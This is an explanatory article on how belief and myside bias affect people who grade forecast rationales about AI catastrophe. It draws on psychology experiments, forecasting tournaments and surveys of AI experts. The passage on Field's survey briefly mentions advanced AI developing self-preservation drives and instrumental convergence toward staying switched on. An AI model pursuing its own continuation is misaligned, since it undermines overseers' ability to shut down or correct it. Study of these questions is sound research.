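# Belief bias when judges rate arguments about AI catastrophe

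## Grading forecasts that cannot be checked, and the two camps on AI catastrophe

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by how well the argument supports it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1920s, mostly with short logic puzzles. It is now a practical problem for people who organise forecasts about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), because somebody has to judge the arguments given for those forecasts, and nearly everyone competent to do so already has an opinion on the conclusion.

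A forecaster in this field typically states a probability, such as a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, and adds a rationale, the written reasoning behind it. A grader, who may be a person or a language model, scores the quality of the rationale. The grader's prior is what they believed about the conclusion before reading the rationale. A useful prior is a probability for a definite event by a definite date, because "worried about AI" can mean 1% to one person and 50% to another.

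### Why organisers grade the reasoning

Most forecasts don't need a grader. When the date arrives, the organiser compares the probability with what happened, often using the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability and y is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Over a few hundred questions, skilled forecasters can be told apart from lucky ones.

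This procedure does not work for a forecast about 2100. The score would come long after the decisions that the forecast should inform, and if the event were human extinction, nobody would be alive to compute it. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, a forecaster who said 5% scores 0.0025 and one who said 0.1% scores 0.000001, both nearly perfect. But a world with a real 5% risk would avoid catastrophe nineteen times out of twenty, so a century without one is weak evidence about which forecaster judged the risk better.

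An organiser might instead trust whoever does best on questions that resolve soon. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allowed a test of that idea. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions, and 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that accuracy on those 38 was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Superforecasters did worse on AI, giving the actual outcomes on four benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions, which also covered topics such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture, so either side can cite part of the results.

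That leaves the reasoning. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that explanations would deserve attention even if outcomes were available, since bare numbers persuade few people and a forecaster can be "right for the wrong reasons". They proposed to reward a rationale for moving its readers towards the truth. If a reader's forecast changes by Δ after reading, the rationale earns

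(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

averaged over all readers. A reader who goes from 30% to 50% on an event that then happens contributes 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. The trouble is that the formula needs y, and for AI catastrophe by 2100 there is no y. For such questions Karger and colleagues suggested reciprocal scoring, in which separate teams of strong forecasters predict each other's median answers and get their results within days. They conceded that agreement between teams may come from misconceptions that the teams share.

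The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions and, as Hadshar describes, also offered prizes for good rationales. With no outcome to check a rationale against, whoever awards the prize has to rely on their own opinion of the reasoning, and they know what conclusion it reaches.

### An invalid argument that most people accept

Take this argument:

> No addictive things are cheap.
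> Some cigarettes are cheap.
> Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid. The premises imply only that some cigarettes, the cheap ones, are not addictive. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic arguments of this kind. Half were valid and half were not, and within each half some conclusions were believable and some were not. In the first experiment the researchers embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles, and told the students to assume that everything in the passage was true. The students had only to answer whether the conclusion followed. These are the percentages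 who said that it did:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions as often as valid ones. In the later experiments, the acceptance rate for these invalid arguments fell to about two thirds, still far above the 6% to 13% for invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Evans and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. One group saw the premises without the passage and did no better. In the third experiment, the researchers told students twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically from the information given.

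Students accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones throughout, but believability had a larger effect on invalid arguments. In the first experiment, it moved acceptance by 46 points for valid arguments and 84 for invalid ones. Later work such as *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* treats this asymmetry as established. One explanation that Evans and colleagues considered is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the reasoning only when they dislike the conclusion. If graders behave the same way, weak rationales gain the most from a grader who already agrees with their conclusions.

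A grader's comments may hold clues to belief bias. In the first experiment, 22 students accepted the invalid but believable conclusion. When they explained their answers, only 6 of them mentioned both premises, and 14 brought in information irrelevant to the logic. But a grader can cite both premises and still reason badly, as those 6 did. Students also did not divide neatly into biased and unbiased. In the third experiment, every student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. An organiser who dropped graders for failing a single trick question would therefore be dropping them nearly at random.

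The analogy between syllogisms and rationales is limited. The experimenter knows whether a syllogism is valid, but a rationale for a 5% risk can support that estimate more or less strongly, and there is no answer key. This makes belief bias harder to prove in a grader and leaves more room for the grader's opinion to affect the rating.

### Myside bias, disagreement and leniency

Myside bias means evaluating or producing arguments in a way that favours one's own opinion on a disputed matter. It overlaps with belief bias, but the cigarette example shows the difference. Nearly everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, and nobody has a stake in it. In that case, belief bias pushes all readers the same way. On a disputed question, readers differ about which conclusion is believable, so belief bias and myside bias occur together and push different graders in opposite directions.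 This partly helps an organiser, because opposite errors can cancel. If every available grader found the same conclusion far-fetched, no choice of panel would help.

Disagreement alone is no bias at all. A grader who puts AI catastrophe at 0.1% can read a rationale for 20%, reject its conclusion, and still give it a high mark for a careful argument from premises that the grader doubts. The error begins when dislike of the conclusion lowers the mark for the support. (A surprising conclusion can also be a fair reason to recheck the steps, so some influence of the prior may be legitimate.)

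Leniency is easy to mistake for bias when looking at a single mark. Suppose one rationale argues for a 20% chance of catastrophe and another for 0.1%. A grader who gives both 9 out of 10 is generous and one who gives both 5 is stern, but neither favours a side. A grader who gives the first 8 and the second 5 may be biased, or may have noticed that the first is better. The evidence of bias comes from comparing graders. If graders who expect catastrophe give 8 and 5, while graders who don't expect it give 5 and 8, at least one set of marks reflects something other than the quality of the texts.

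### How far apart people stand

This matters more when graders' priors differ widely, as they do on AI catastrophe. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, about eight times as high.

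Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that participants were looking for confirming evidence, since any embarrassment over a wrong forecast lay far in the future. Their data are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, the same people would probably also look for confirmation when reading rationales.

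The experts and superforecasters also differed in ways that had little to do with knowledge. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, according to the tournament report as quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Some of the gap between their forecasts may therefore reflect which networks the organisers recruited from.

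The names of the two camps come from a follow-up project in 2023, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited people from both ends of the range of opinion. The concerned camp gives AI catastrophe a substantial probability, and the sceptical camp gives it a very small one. By the end of the project, the median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or an unrecoverable collapse) was 20% in the concerned camp and 0.12% in the sceptical camp, a more than 160-fold difference. Most people fall somewhere between the camps, which are best understood as regions on a scale.

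AI researchers' estimates alone span that whole scale. A 2023 survey asked them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Language models' estimates, as the title indicates, cluster much more tightly. The researchers' mean is about three times their median, which indicates that a minority gave very high estimates. The sample is also open to dispute, since only 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part, about one in seven. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined after reading the questions because he thought their framing promoted the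 idea of an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Self-selection can shift a group much further than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the same survey. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys, but a panel of graders recruited from that audience would have had a median around ten times that of the surveyed researchers.

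The Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in May and June 2026 and published the newest figures in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Two graders can therefore agree entirely about how dangerous a given kind of AI would be and still disagree fivefold about a rationale's conclusion, because they expect different rates of progress.

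The old division between experts and superforecasters looks less reliable in 2026. For a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from 2026, reports that superforecasters expected highly capable AI slightly earlier than experts did. The institute's summary gives the 2026 catastrophe medians for experts only, so the gap on catastrophe may persist. But job title is a poor guide to which camp a forecaster belongs to, and a panel with equal numbers of experts and superforecasters may not be balanced.

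Individual statements are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for human extinction with no date attached, but Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Policy views also don't show how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. In a survey described in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, and a person who puts catastrophe at 1% could easily be among them.

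### When most graders come from one camp

Suppose that every grader adds b points to a rationale whose conclusion matches the grader's own, and that a share s of the panel belongs to the concerned camp and the rest to the sceptical camp. If two equally good rationales argue for a 20% and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the first gets an average bonus of s × b and the second (1 − s) × b, so the first scores (2s − 1) × b higher. With an evenly split panel the difference is zero. With eight concerned graders out of ten it is 0.6b, which is enough to decide a prize between close entries if b is one point on a ten-point scale. With eight sceptics, the second rationale leads by the same margin. Experiments on how people rate arguments give some idea of how large b is in practice.

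That expression does not include the quality of the reasoning. Hiring more graders from the same pool averages away their random errors but leaves their shared lean toward one conclusion intact. Writers who want the prize will also learn which conclusion the panel likes. An organiser who looks only at the results would find close agreement among graders and a clear winner, as they would if there were a real difference in quality.

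## How much agreement raises ratings in experiments on arguments

Psychologists have measured b, the bonus that a grader gives to a conclusion they share, using arguments about politics, where readers start from opposite views. The syllogism experiments can't be used to estimate b because nearly all the students found the same conclusions believable. The agreement effect is how many points higher an argument scores with readers who share its conclusion than with readers who reject it. The quality effect is how many points higher a good argument scores than a poor one for the same conclusion. In several experiments the agreement effect was larger than the quality effect, in one case about three times as large.

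### Rating arguments on abortion, guns and fracking

The threefold figure comes from *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, a 2025 paper in *Cognition* by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London. The paper reports three experiments. Participants first rated claims on eight political topics, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, on a seven-point scale from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then read one argument on each topic and rated its quality on a six-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good".

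Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that participants rated good arguments higher than poor ones, but that agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings about three times as much. The good arguments summarised evidence from a website that sets out both sides of public disputes. The poor ones mostly restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. The researchers checked the materials on 49 people, who saw the good and poor versions side by side.

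Asking participants for their beliefs first might cause this effect. Someone who has just declared that abortion should be illegal may take the question as a hint that their opinion should count. Deans-Browne and Singmann therefore ran a second experiment in which half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs and half rated them afterwards. The order made no apparent difference. The effect also persisted when the sample was markedly less educated. An organiser can probably record graders' priors before grading without making the bias worse, although graders whose names are attached to their answers may behave differently from anonymous online participants.

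The third experiment, which had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, provided the most telling check. Some of its arguments were internally inconsistent, with evidence for the conclusion at the beginning and end and evidence against it in the middle. A similar argument from a related study opens with the safety of abortion, turns to the objection that abortion makes human life disposable, returns to women's bodily autonomy and concludes that abortion should remain legal. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning versions contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics.

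This comes close to a mirrored pair, meaning two arguments that match in structure and strength of evidence but reach opposite conclusions. When both versions use the same evidence, a left-leaning reader can't prefer the left-leaning one because its evidence is more familiar or comes from sources they trust, as they might with ordinary arguments. Each reader may still have sincerely given more weight to the sentences on their own side, which would be reasonable on some Bayesian accounts. But Deans-Browne told Hedrih that these arguments "did not make much sense if you read them carefully", so a careful reader should have marked down both versions.

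### How stable the threefold ratio is

Two follow-ups from the same laboratory report enough numbers to show how the ratio arises. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) analysed how 152 American participants rated 75-word arguments. For each step up in belief in a claim, ratings rose by 0.30 points for arguments supporting it and fell by 0.35 for arguments opposing it, an average effect of 0.325. The belief scale has six steps, so the largest possible agreement effect was about 0.325 × 6 = 1.95 points. Good arguments were rated 1.45 points higher than appeals to authority and 0.79 points higher than inconsistent arguments.

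Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, repeated the rating task with 112 Americans and found a smaller effect, 0.20 points per step.

| Study | Poor arguments used | Agreement effect, end to end | Quality effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deans-Browne and colleagues | Appeals to authority | 1.95 | 1.45 | 1.3 |
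| Deans-Browne and colleagues | Inconsistent | 1.95 | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues | Inconsistent | 1.2 | 0.68 | 1.8 |

The ratio of the agreement effect to the quality effect depends heavily on the materials. If the poor arguments are only slightly worse than the good ones, the quality effect is small and the ratio is large. The same would happen in a prize contest whose finalists are all competent. Differences in quality among them might change ratings by half a point, while the agreement effect would be as large as before.

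The ratio also depends on how far apart the readers' beliefs are. All the agreement effects in the table compare a reader who finds a claim extremely false with one who finds it extremely true. Two readers one step on either side of neutral would differ by only 0.65 points at the 2024 rate, less than either quality effect in that study. This fits the abstract of the Cognition paper, which claims only that beliefs play "at least as large a role" as quality, not one three times as large.

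An effect of 1.2 to 1.95 points on a six-point scale is 24% to 39% of the scale's five-point range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the same share of the range would be about 2.2 to 3.5 points. If b were that large, a panel with eight concerned graders out of ten would rate a rationale for a 20% risk 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than an equally good one for 0.1%. The conversion is crude and assumes that every grader holds an extreme view, so these figures are better treated as a high estimate than as a forecast.

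The syllogism experiments suggested that agreement would raise the ratings of weak arguments most. In the two follow-ups, however, it raised the ratings of good and poor arguments by about the same amount. The question isn't settled, since Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023), in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, found that under a different statistical model of their data, people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from poor ones.

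### Why readers mark down conclusions they reject

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, proposed that readers search harder for flaws in arguments they dislike. Reading an argument automatically brings to mind what readers already believe. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, they deliberately search memory for material against it, such as objections to the premise, and what they find lowers their rating. Arguments they agree with don't set off this search, so the flaws in them are more likely to go unnoticed.

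A simpler explanation is that people just have more material in memory for their own side. If so, agreeable and disagreeable arguments should bring up about the same number of thoughts. Edwards and Smith instead predicted that people would have more thoughts about disagreeable arguments and take longer to read them.

In one experiment, 54 students at the University of Michigan gave their opinions on seven issues, then four to six weeks later read 14 arguments, one for each side of each issue. Each argument had a single premise and a conclusion. The students were asked to judge how far the conclusion followed from the premise, and reminded that this was different from agreeing with it. On five of the seven issues, they rated the arguments they disagreed with about half as strong as the ones they agreed with, and took longer to read them. Later they had three minutes per conclusion to write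 down their thoughts. For conclusions they rejected, they typically wrote two to three times as many objections as supporting points.

A grader who works this way may list only real flaws in a rationale for a 20% risk and still mark it unfairly, because they never looked as hard at the rationale for 0.1%. The number of objections is also a poor guide to a rationale's quality. On three issues, students tended to repeat the same objection in different words more often when they disliked the conclusion, even though the instructions asked for distinct points. The difference was only marginally significant.

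The other two issues, the death penalty for murderers under 16 and random checks of drivers' blood alcohol, showed no agreement effect. Edwards and Smith suggest that students knew and cared less about them. That may be so, but students reported almost the same knowledge of adoption by gay couples (2.50 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.48 for each of these two issues), where the effect was strong.

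There is somewhat better evidence that strength of feeling matters. In a second experiment, the researchers chose 85 Brown University students with similar factual knowledge of the death penalty and had them judge one argument against it. Among those who rejected the conclusion, students with strong feelings about the issue rated the argument lower than those with weak feelings. People who volunteer to grade rationales about AI catastrophe usually know the subject and often care a great deal about it, so they probably resemble these students more than the students who judged roadside checks.

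Readers might also fill out an agreeable argument from what they already know and then credit the argument with the additions. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues checked for this with a surprise memory test. If readers had embellished the agreeable arguments, they should have "recognised" supporting statements that weren't in them. The researchers found a slight tendency to do this for inconsistent arguments and none for good ones, which is too little to explain the ratings.

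Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, found no sign that readers catch more of the real flaws in arguments they disagree with, as you would expect if they checked those arguments harder. Students read one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence, each with a claim and a reason, and marked them "acceptable" or "flawed" according to whether the reason supported the claim. In half of the arguments the reason was irrelevant. For example, one denied that television violence causes real violence on the grounds that violent programmes contain mostly males.

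This design measures how well students tell sound arguments from unsound ones separately from how readily they accept arguments of either kind. A rating combines the two. Suppose one student accepts 80% of the sound arguments and 40% of the unsound ones, and another accepts 60% and 20%. By the standard measure, they are equally good at telling sound from unsound, but the first accepts arguments more readily. In three experiments with 40, 118 and 173 students, Wolfe and Kurby found that agreement made students accept arguments more readily but had no detectable effect on how well they told sound from unsound. Students with neutral opinions were no better at telling them apart.

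This is moderately good news for an organiser, because a grader who applies a lower threshold to one side can still rank the rationales on that side correctly. For example, they may correctly rank five rationales for a 20% risk even if they misjudge how those five compare with a rationale for 0.1%. However, Wolfe and Kurby's students made yes-or-no judgments on only two topics, and a prize contest usually needs to compare rationales for different conclusions.

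### Whether skill protects against the effect

Measuring skill requires some standard of what a good argument is. The usual tool is the Argument Evaluation Test, which Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced in 1997. In each item, one person gives an opinion with a reason, another offers a counter-argument, and the first replies with a rebuttal. Participants, who have already given their own views on the 23 topics, rate the quality of the rebuttal. The standard is the median rating of eight experts, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in *How to test rationality*, a thread on a philosophy discussion site.

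A regression then estimates how closely each participant's ratings follow the experts' ratings and how closely they follow the participant's own opinions. According to Deans-Browne and colleagues' summary, participants' opinions predicted their ratings better than the experts' ratings did, and a 2012 study found the same pattern. Wolfe and Kurby add that participants who followed the experts more closely were less influenced by their own opinions.

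The test is only as neutral as the experts who make its answer key. Philosophers can probably agree on whether a rebuttal about some public policy answers the counter-argument. But eight specialists in AI risk would fall somewhere on the range from concerned to sceptical, and if all eight were concerned, their key could count a sceptical grader's fair judgments as errors.

Evidence on whether reasoning skill helps is mixed, even when there is a reliable answer key for which arguments are sound. Wolfe and Kurby gave the 173 students in their last experiment 18 questions from the American law school admission test. Students with higher scores were better at separating sound from unsound arguments, but agreement shifted their threshold for calling an argument sound just as much as it did for students with lower scores.

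Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments on cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. Participants gave an average of 2.63 out of 5 to fallacies that supported their own attitudes and 1.98 to fallacies that opposed them, despite instructions to be objective. Attitudes explained 21% of the variation in ratings on average. Thinking styles and scientific reasoning together explained a further 7.4%, and people who scored well on these were especially good at rejecting fallacies on their own side. (One of the best predictors was open-mindedness towards contrary evidence, which matters for choosing a panel.)

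The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. Marin and colleagues scored participants on the fallacies alone and used 20 strong arguments as filler. A participant who rates every argument low will therefore look good at detecting fallacies, but may just be a harsh rater. Wolfe and Kurby's design can separate harshness from skill, so their less encouraging result deserves more weight on this point, although their sample was much smaller and consisted entirely of students.

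About a third of the Finnish participants reported knowing quite a lot or more about the rules of argumentation, often from university courses, but this knowledge had almost no relation to their ratings once the analysis accounted for attitudes and thinking styles.

The Finns rated attacks on the opponent's character lowest, at 1.71 on average. They found it hardest to spot slippery slopes (2.67), which rest on unfounded predictions of what will follow, and appeals to ignorance (2.61), which treat a lack of disproof as proof. Rationales about AI catastrophe are prone to both. A concerned writer can argue that nobody has shown advanced AI to be safe, and a sceptical writer that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Each may spot the flaw more easily in the other's argument.

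### From online participants to trained graders

Agreement has raised ratings in American, Finnish and British samples and on a wide range of topics, so the direction of the effect is well supported. The newest study, *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026), gave identical arguments about immigration and asylum to 840 UK adults over two experiments. Participants favourable to immigrants rated the pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and those opposed did the reverse. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't narrow the estimate of how much agreement raises ratings.

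The size of the effect in a real grading exercise is much less certain. Deans-Browne and his colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people small sums to take part in studies. Of the 187 participants in the 2024 study, 34 failed the attention checks and were excluded from the analysis. Edwards and Smith relied on students, as did Wolfe and Kurby, and about a third of the Finnish participants were also students. None of the experiments trained participants to grade or held them responsible for their marks, and the longest texts in the rating studies described here were 75 words. A rationale about AI catastrophe can run to several pages, and its graders may have a scoring guide, colleagues who compare notes and a reputation to protect.

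Expertise probably raises the quality effect. Muenchow, Richter and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which psychological scientists did better than first-year psychology students at judging informal arguments and detecting fallacies. But expertise may not lower the agreement effect, as Wolfe and Kurby's good reasoners showed. If training doubled the 2024 quality effect for inconsistent arguments, from 0.79 to 1.58 points, and left the agreement effect at 1.95, the ratio of agreement effect to quality effect would fall from 2.5 to 1.2. Two graders at opposite ends of the belief scale would still rate the same text 1.95 points apart.

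Length could either weaken or strengthen the effect of agreement on ratings. A long rationale gives a fair-minded grader much more to go on than a paragraph, including whether the author has dealt with the obvious objections. But it is also harder to keep in mind as a whole, and Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point out that people rely more on their beliefs when a reasoning task is complex. A grader looking for flaws will also find more of them in ten pages than in 75 words.

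The experiments also tested claims that a participant could call true or false, and no study described here used arguments for a numerical estimate. Forecasters who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20% and at 0.12% both think it probably won't happen, but they disagree about how improbable it is. It is therefore unclear how many steps on the belief scale separate the concerned camp from the sceptical camp, or whether a grader whose own estimate is 5% would treat a rationale for 20% as coming from their own side or the other.

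## What is known about people who rate arguments on AI risk

No published experiment appears to have directly measured the agreement effect for AI risk. Such an experiment would record each grader's prior, then have them grade mirrored pairs of rationales, one arguing that the risk is high and the other that it is low. The closest studies have only parts of this design. Two surveys recorded people's views and then asked how convincing they found a text, but every text about the risk argued that it was serious. A longer project had people who thought the risk was high and people who thought it was low discuss it for eight weeks, but nobody graded arguments. Two essay contests used judges whose probability estimates were published, but they paid entrants for changing the judges' minds, which makes the choice of winners hard to interpret.

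### Two outlooks among AI experts

The closest study is Field's (2025) survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About two thirds were academic researchers, and the rest included industry engineers and a small group of AI safety researchers. Their beliefs clustered into two outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and considered warnings of catastrophe overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation.

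These are clusters of correlated answers, and many people don't fit neatly into either. Before the reading part of the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Graders recruited from AI research at large would probably include many people like this.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain AI safety terms. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed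 that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Unfamiliarity could still affect grading. If a rationale for a 20% risk relies on instrumental convergence without explaining it, a sceptical grader may mark it down because they have never met the idea. That would look like belief bias, but a paragraph of explanation might fix it.

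In the next part of the survey, Field randomly gave each participant one of four passages. The passage by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, summarised the case for worrying about advanced AI. Bill Joy's warned about powerful technologies in general, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic near future. The fourth, a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, didn't mention existential risk and served as a baseline. Participants then rated on a five-point scale whether the arguments and evidence were "plausible and convincing", and they rated Russell's passage highest. Their beliefs shifted slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance.

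Field measured each reader's views and collected a rating from the same reader, but reports the ratings by passage only. Splitting them by outlook would be of limited help. No passage argued that the risk is low, so a higher mark for Russell from concerned readers could reflect a tendency to rate generously or better knowledge of the subject rather than belief bias. The sample is also small. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per passage, and perhaps two or three of each 22 were safety researchers.

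It is hard to diagnose bias from a reader's written comments. One respondent complained that the author extrapolated "naively" from data points. Another found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Both objections are about the reasoning, and both may be correct. But the students in Edwards and Smith's experiments also raised more objections to arguments whose conclusions they rejected.

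In an earlier pilot, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate introductory readings from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were, then combined the three ratings. Essays by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt came first, and pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both well known among people worried about AI, came last. Because the combined score includes agreement, it favours texts whose conclusions the researchers already accepted. A commenter pointed out that Steinhardt's essays make no explicit claim about existential risk. They may have come first because their conclusions were mild, but the researchers also said they wanted empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches, which would produce the same ranking. The pilot's results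 don't include the researchers' prior views, so they can't separate these explanations.

### How arguments move the public

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, by the research group AI Impacts. Participants first estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the arguments came from a list AI Impacts had compiled. One of these was that humans dominate other animals because of superior abilities, so an AI "species" with still greater abilities would dominate humans. The eleventh, a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

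All eleven arguments averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the music argument was the third most compelling. The public may be unable to tell relevant arguments from irrelevant ones, or participants may have taken the question literally, since the passage is a reasonable argument that AI will matter to music. An organiser who asks graders only how "compelling" a rationale is also risks getting an answer to a different question from the one intended.

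In the main round, 65% of people left their probability estimate unchanged, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, for an average increase of about 1.3 percentage points. The music argument was the third worst at raising estimates, so changes in probability were slightly better than ratings for identifying it as a weak argument. But estimates moved more in both directions when people used a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

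In an earlier round, estimates had mostly moved in the opposite direction. Each argument came with a few short counter-arguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. One reader of the AI Impacts list thought its counter-arguments were consistently bad, so even weak objections may be enough to reverse the direction. Many of those who lowered their estimates still said the argument was fairly compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

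It can be reasonable to lower one's estimate of AI risk after reading an argument for that risk. The argument that did worst at raising estimates was an appeal to expert opinion, which cited median estimates from expert groups, often between 0.4% and 5%. The poll's participants started with a mean estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so most of them would have had to lower their estimates to agree with the experts. How far a rationale moves a reader therefore depends on the reader's starting estimate as well as the rationale's quality.

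AI Impacts called the poll small and scrappy, and posted the raw data for others to analyse. The data include each person's starting estimate and rating, so someone could check whether people who began more worried found the risk arguments more compelling. Ratings of the music argument would give a rough measure of how generously worried people rate arguments in general. This would be a weak test, because each argument had only about 45 raters and none argued for a low risk, but it is probably the easiest one available.

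Estimates moved more at the Harvard talk in March 2026, where 89 people answered the same question before and after hearing the case that advanced AI threatens extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them, and the mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. Familiarity with the subject predicted who moved. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates, compared with none of the 10 who called themselves experts. Starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved, though they might have if people resisted arguments against their own view. This is only mild evidence against such resistance, because the audience had chosen to attend, the speaker co-wrote the paper, and nobody rated the arguments.

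### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its follow-up to the 2022 tournament as an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It took place in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned participants. The two groups read background material, held video calls and looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their minds about the long-term risk. These are the groups' medians:

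| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
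| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

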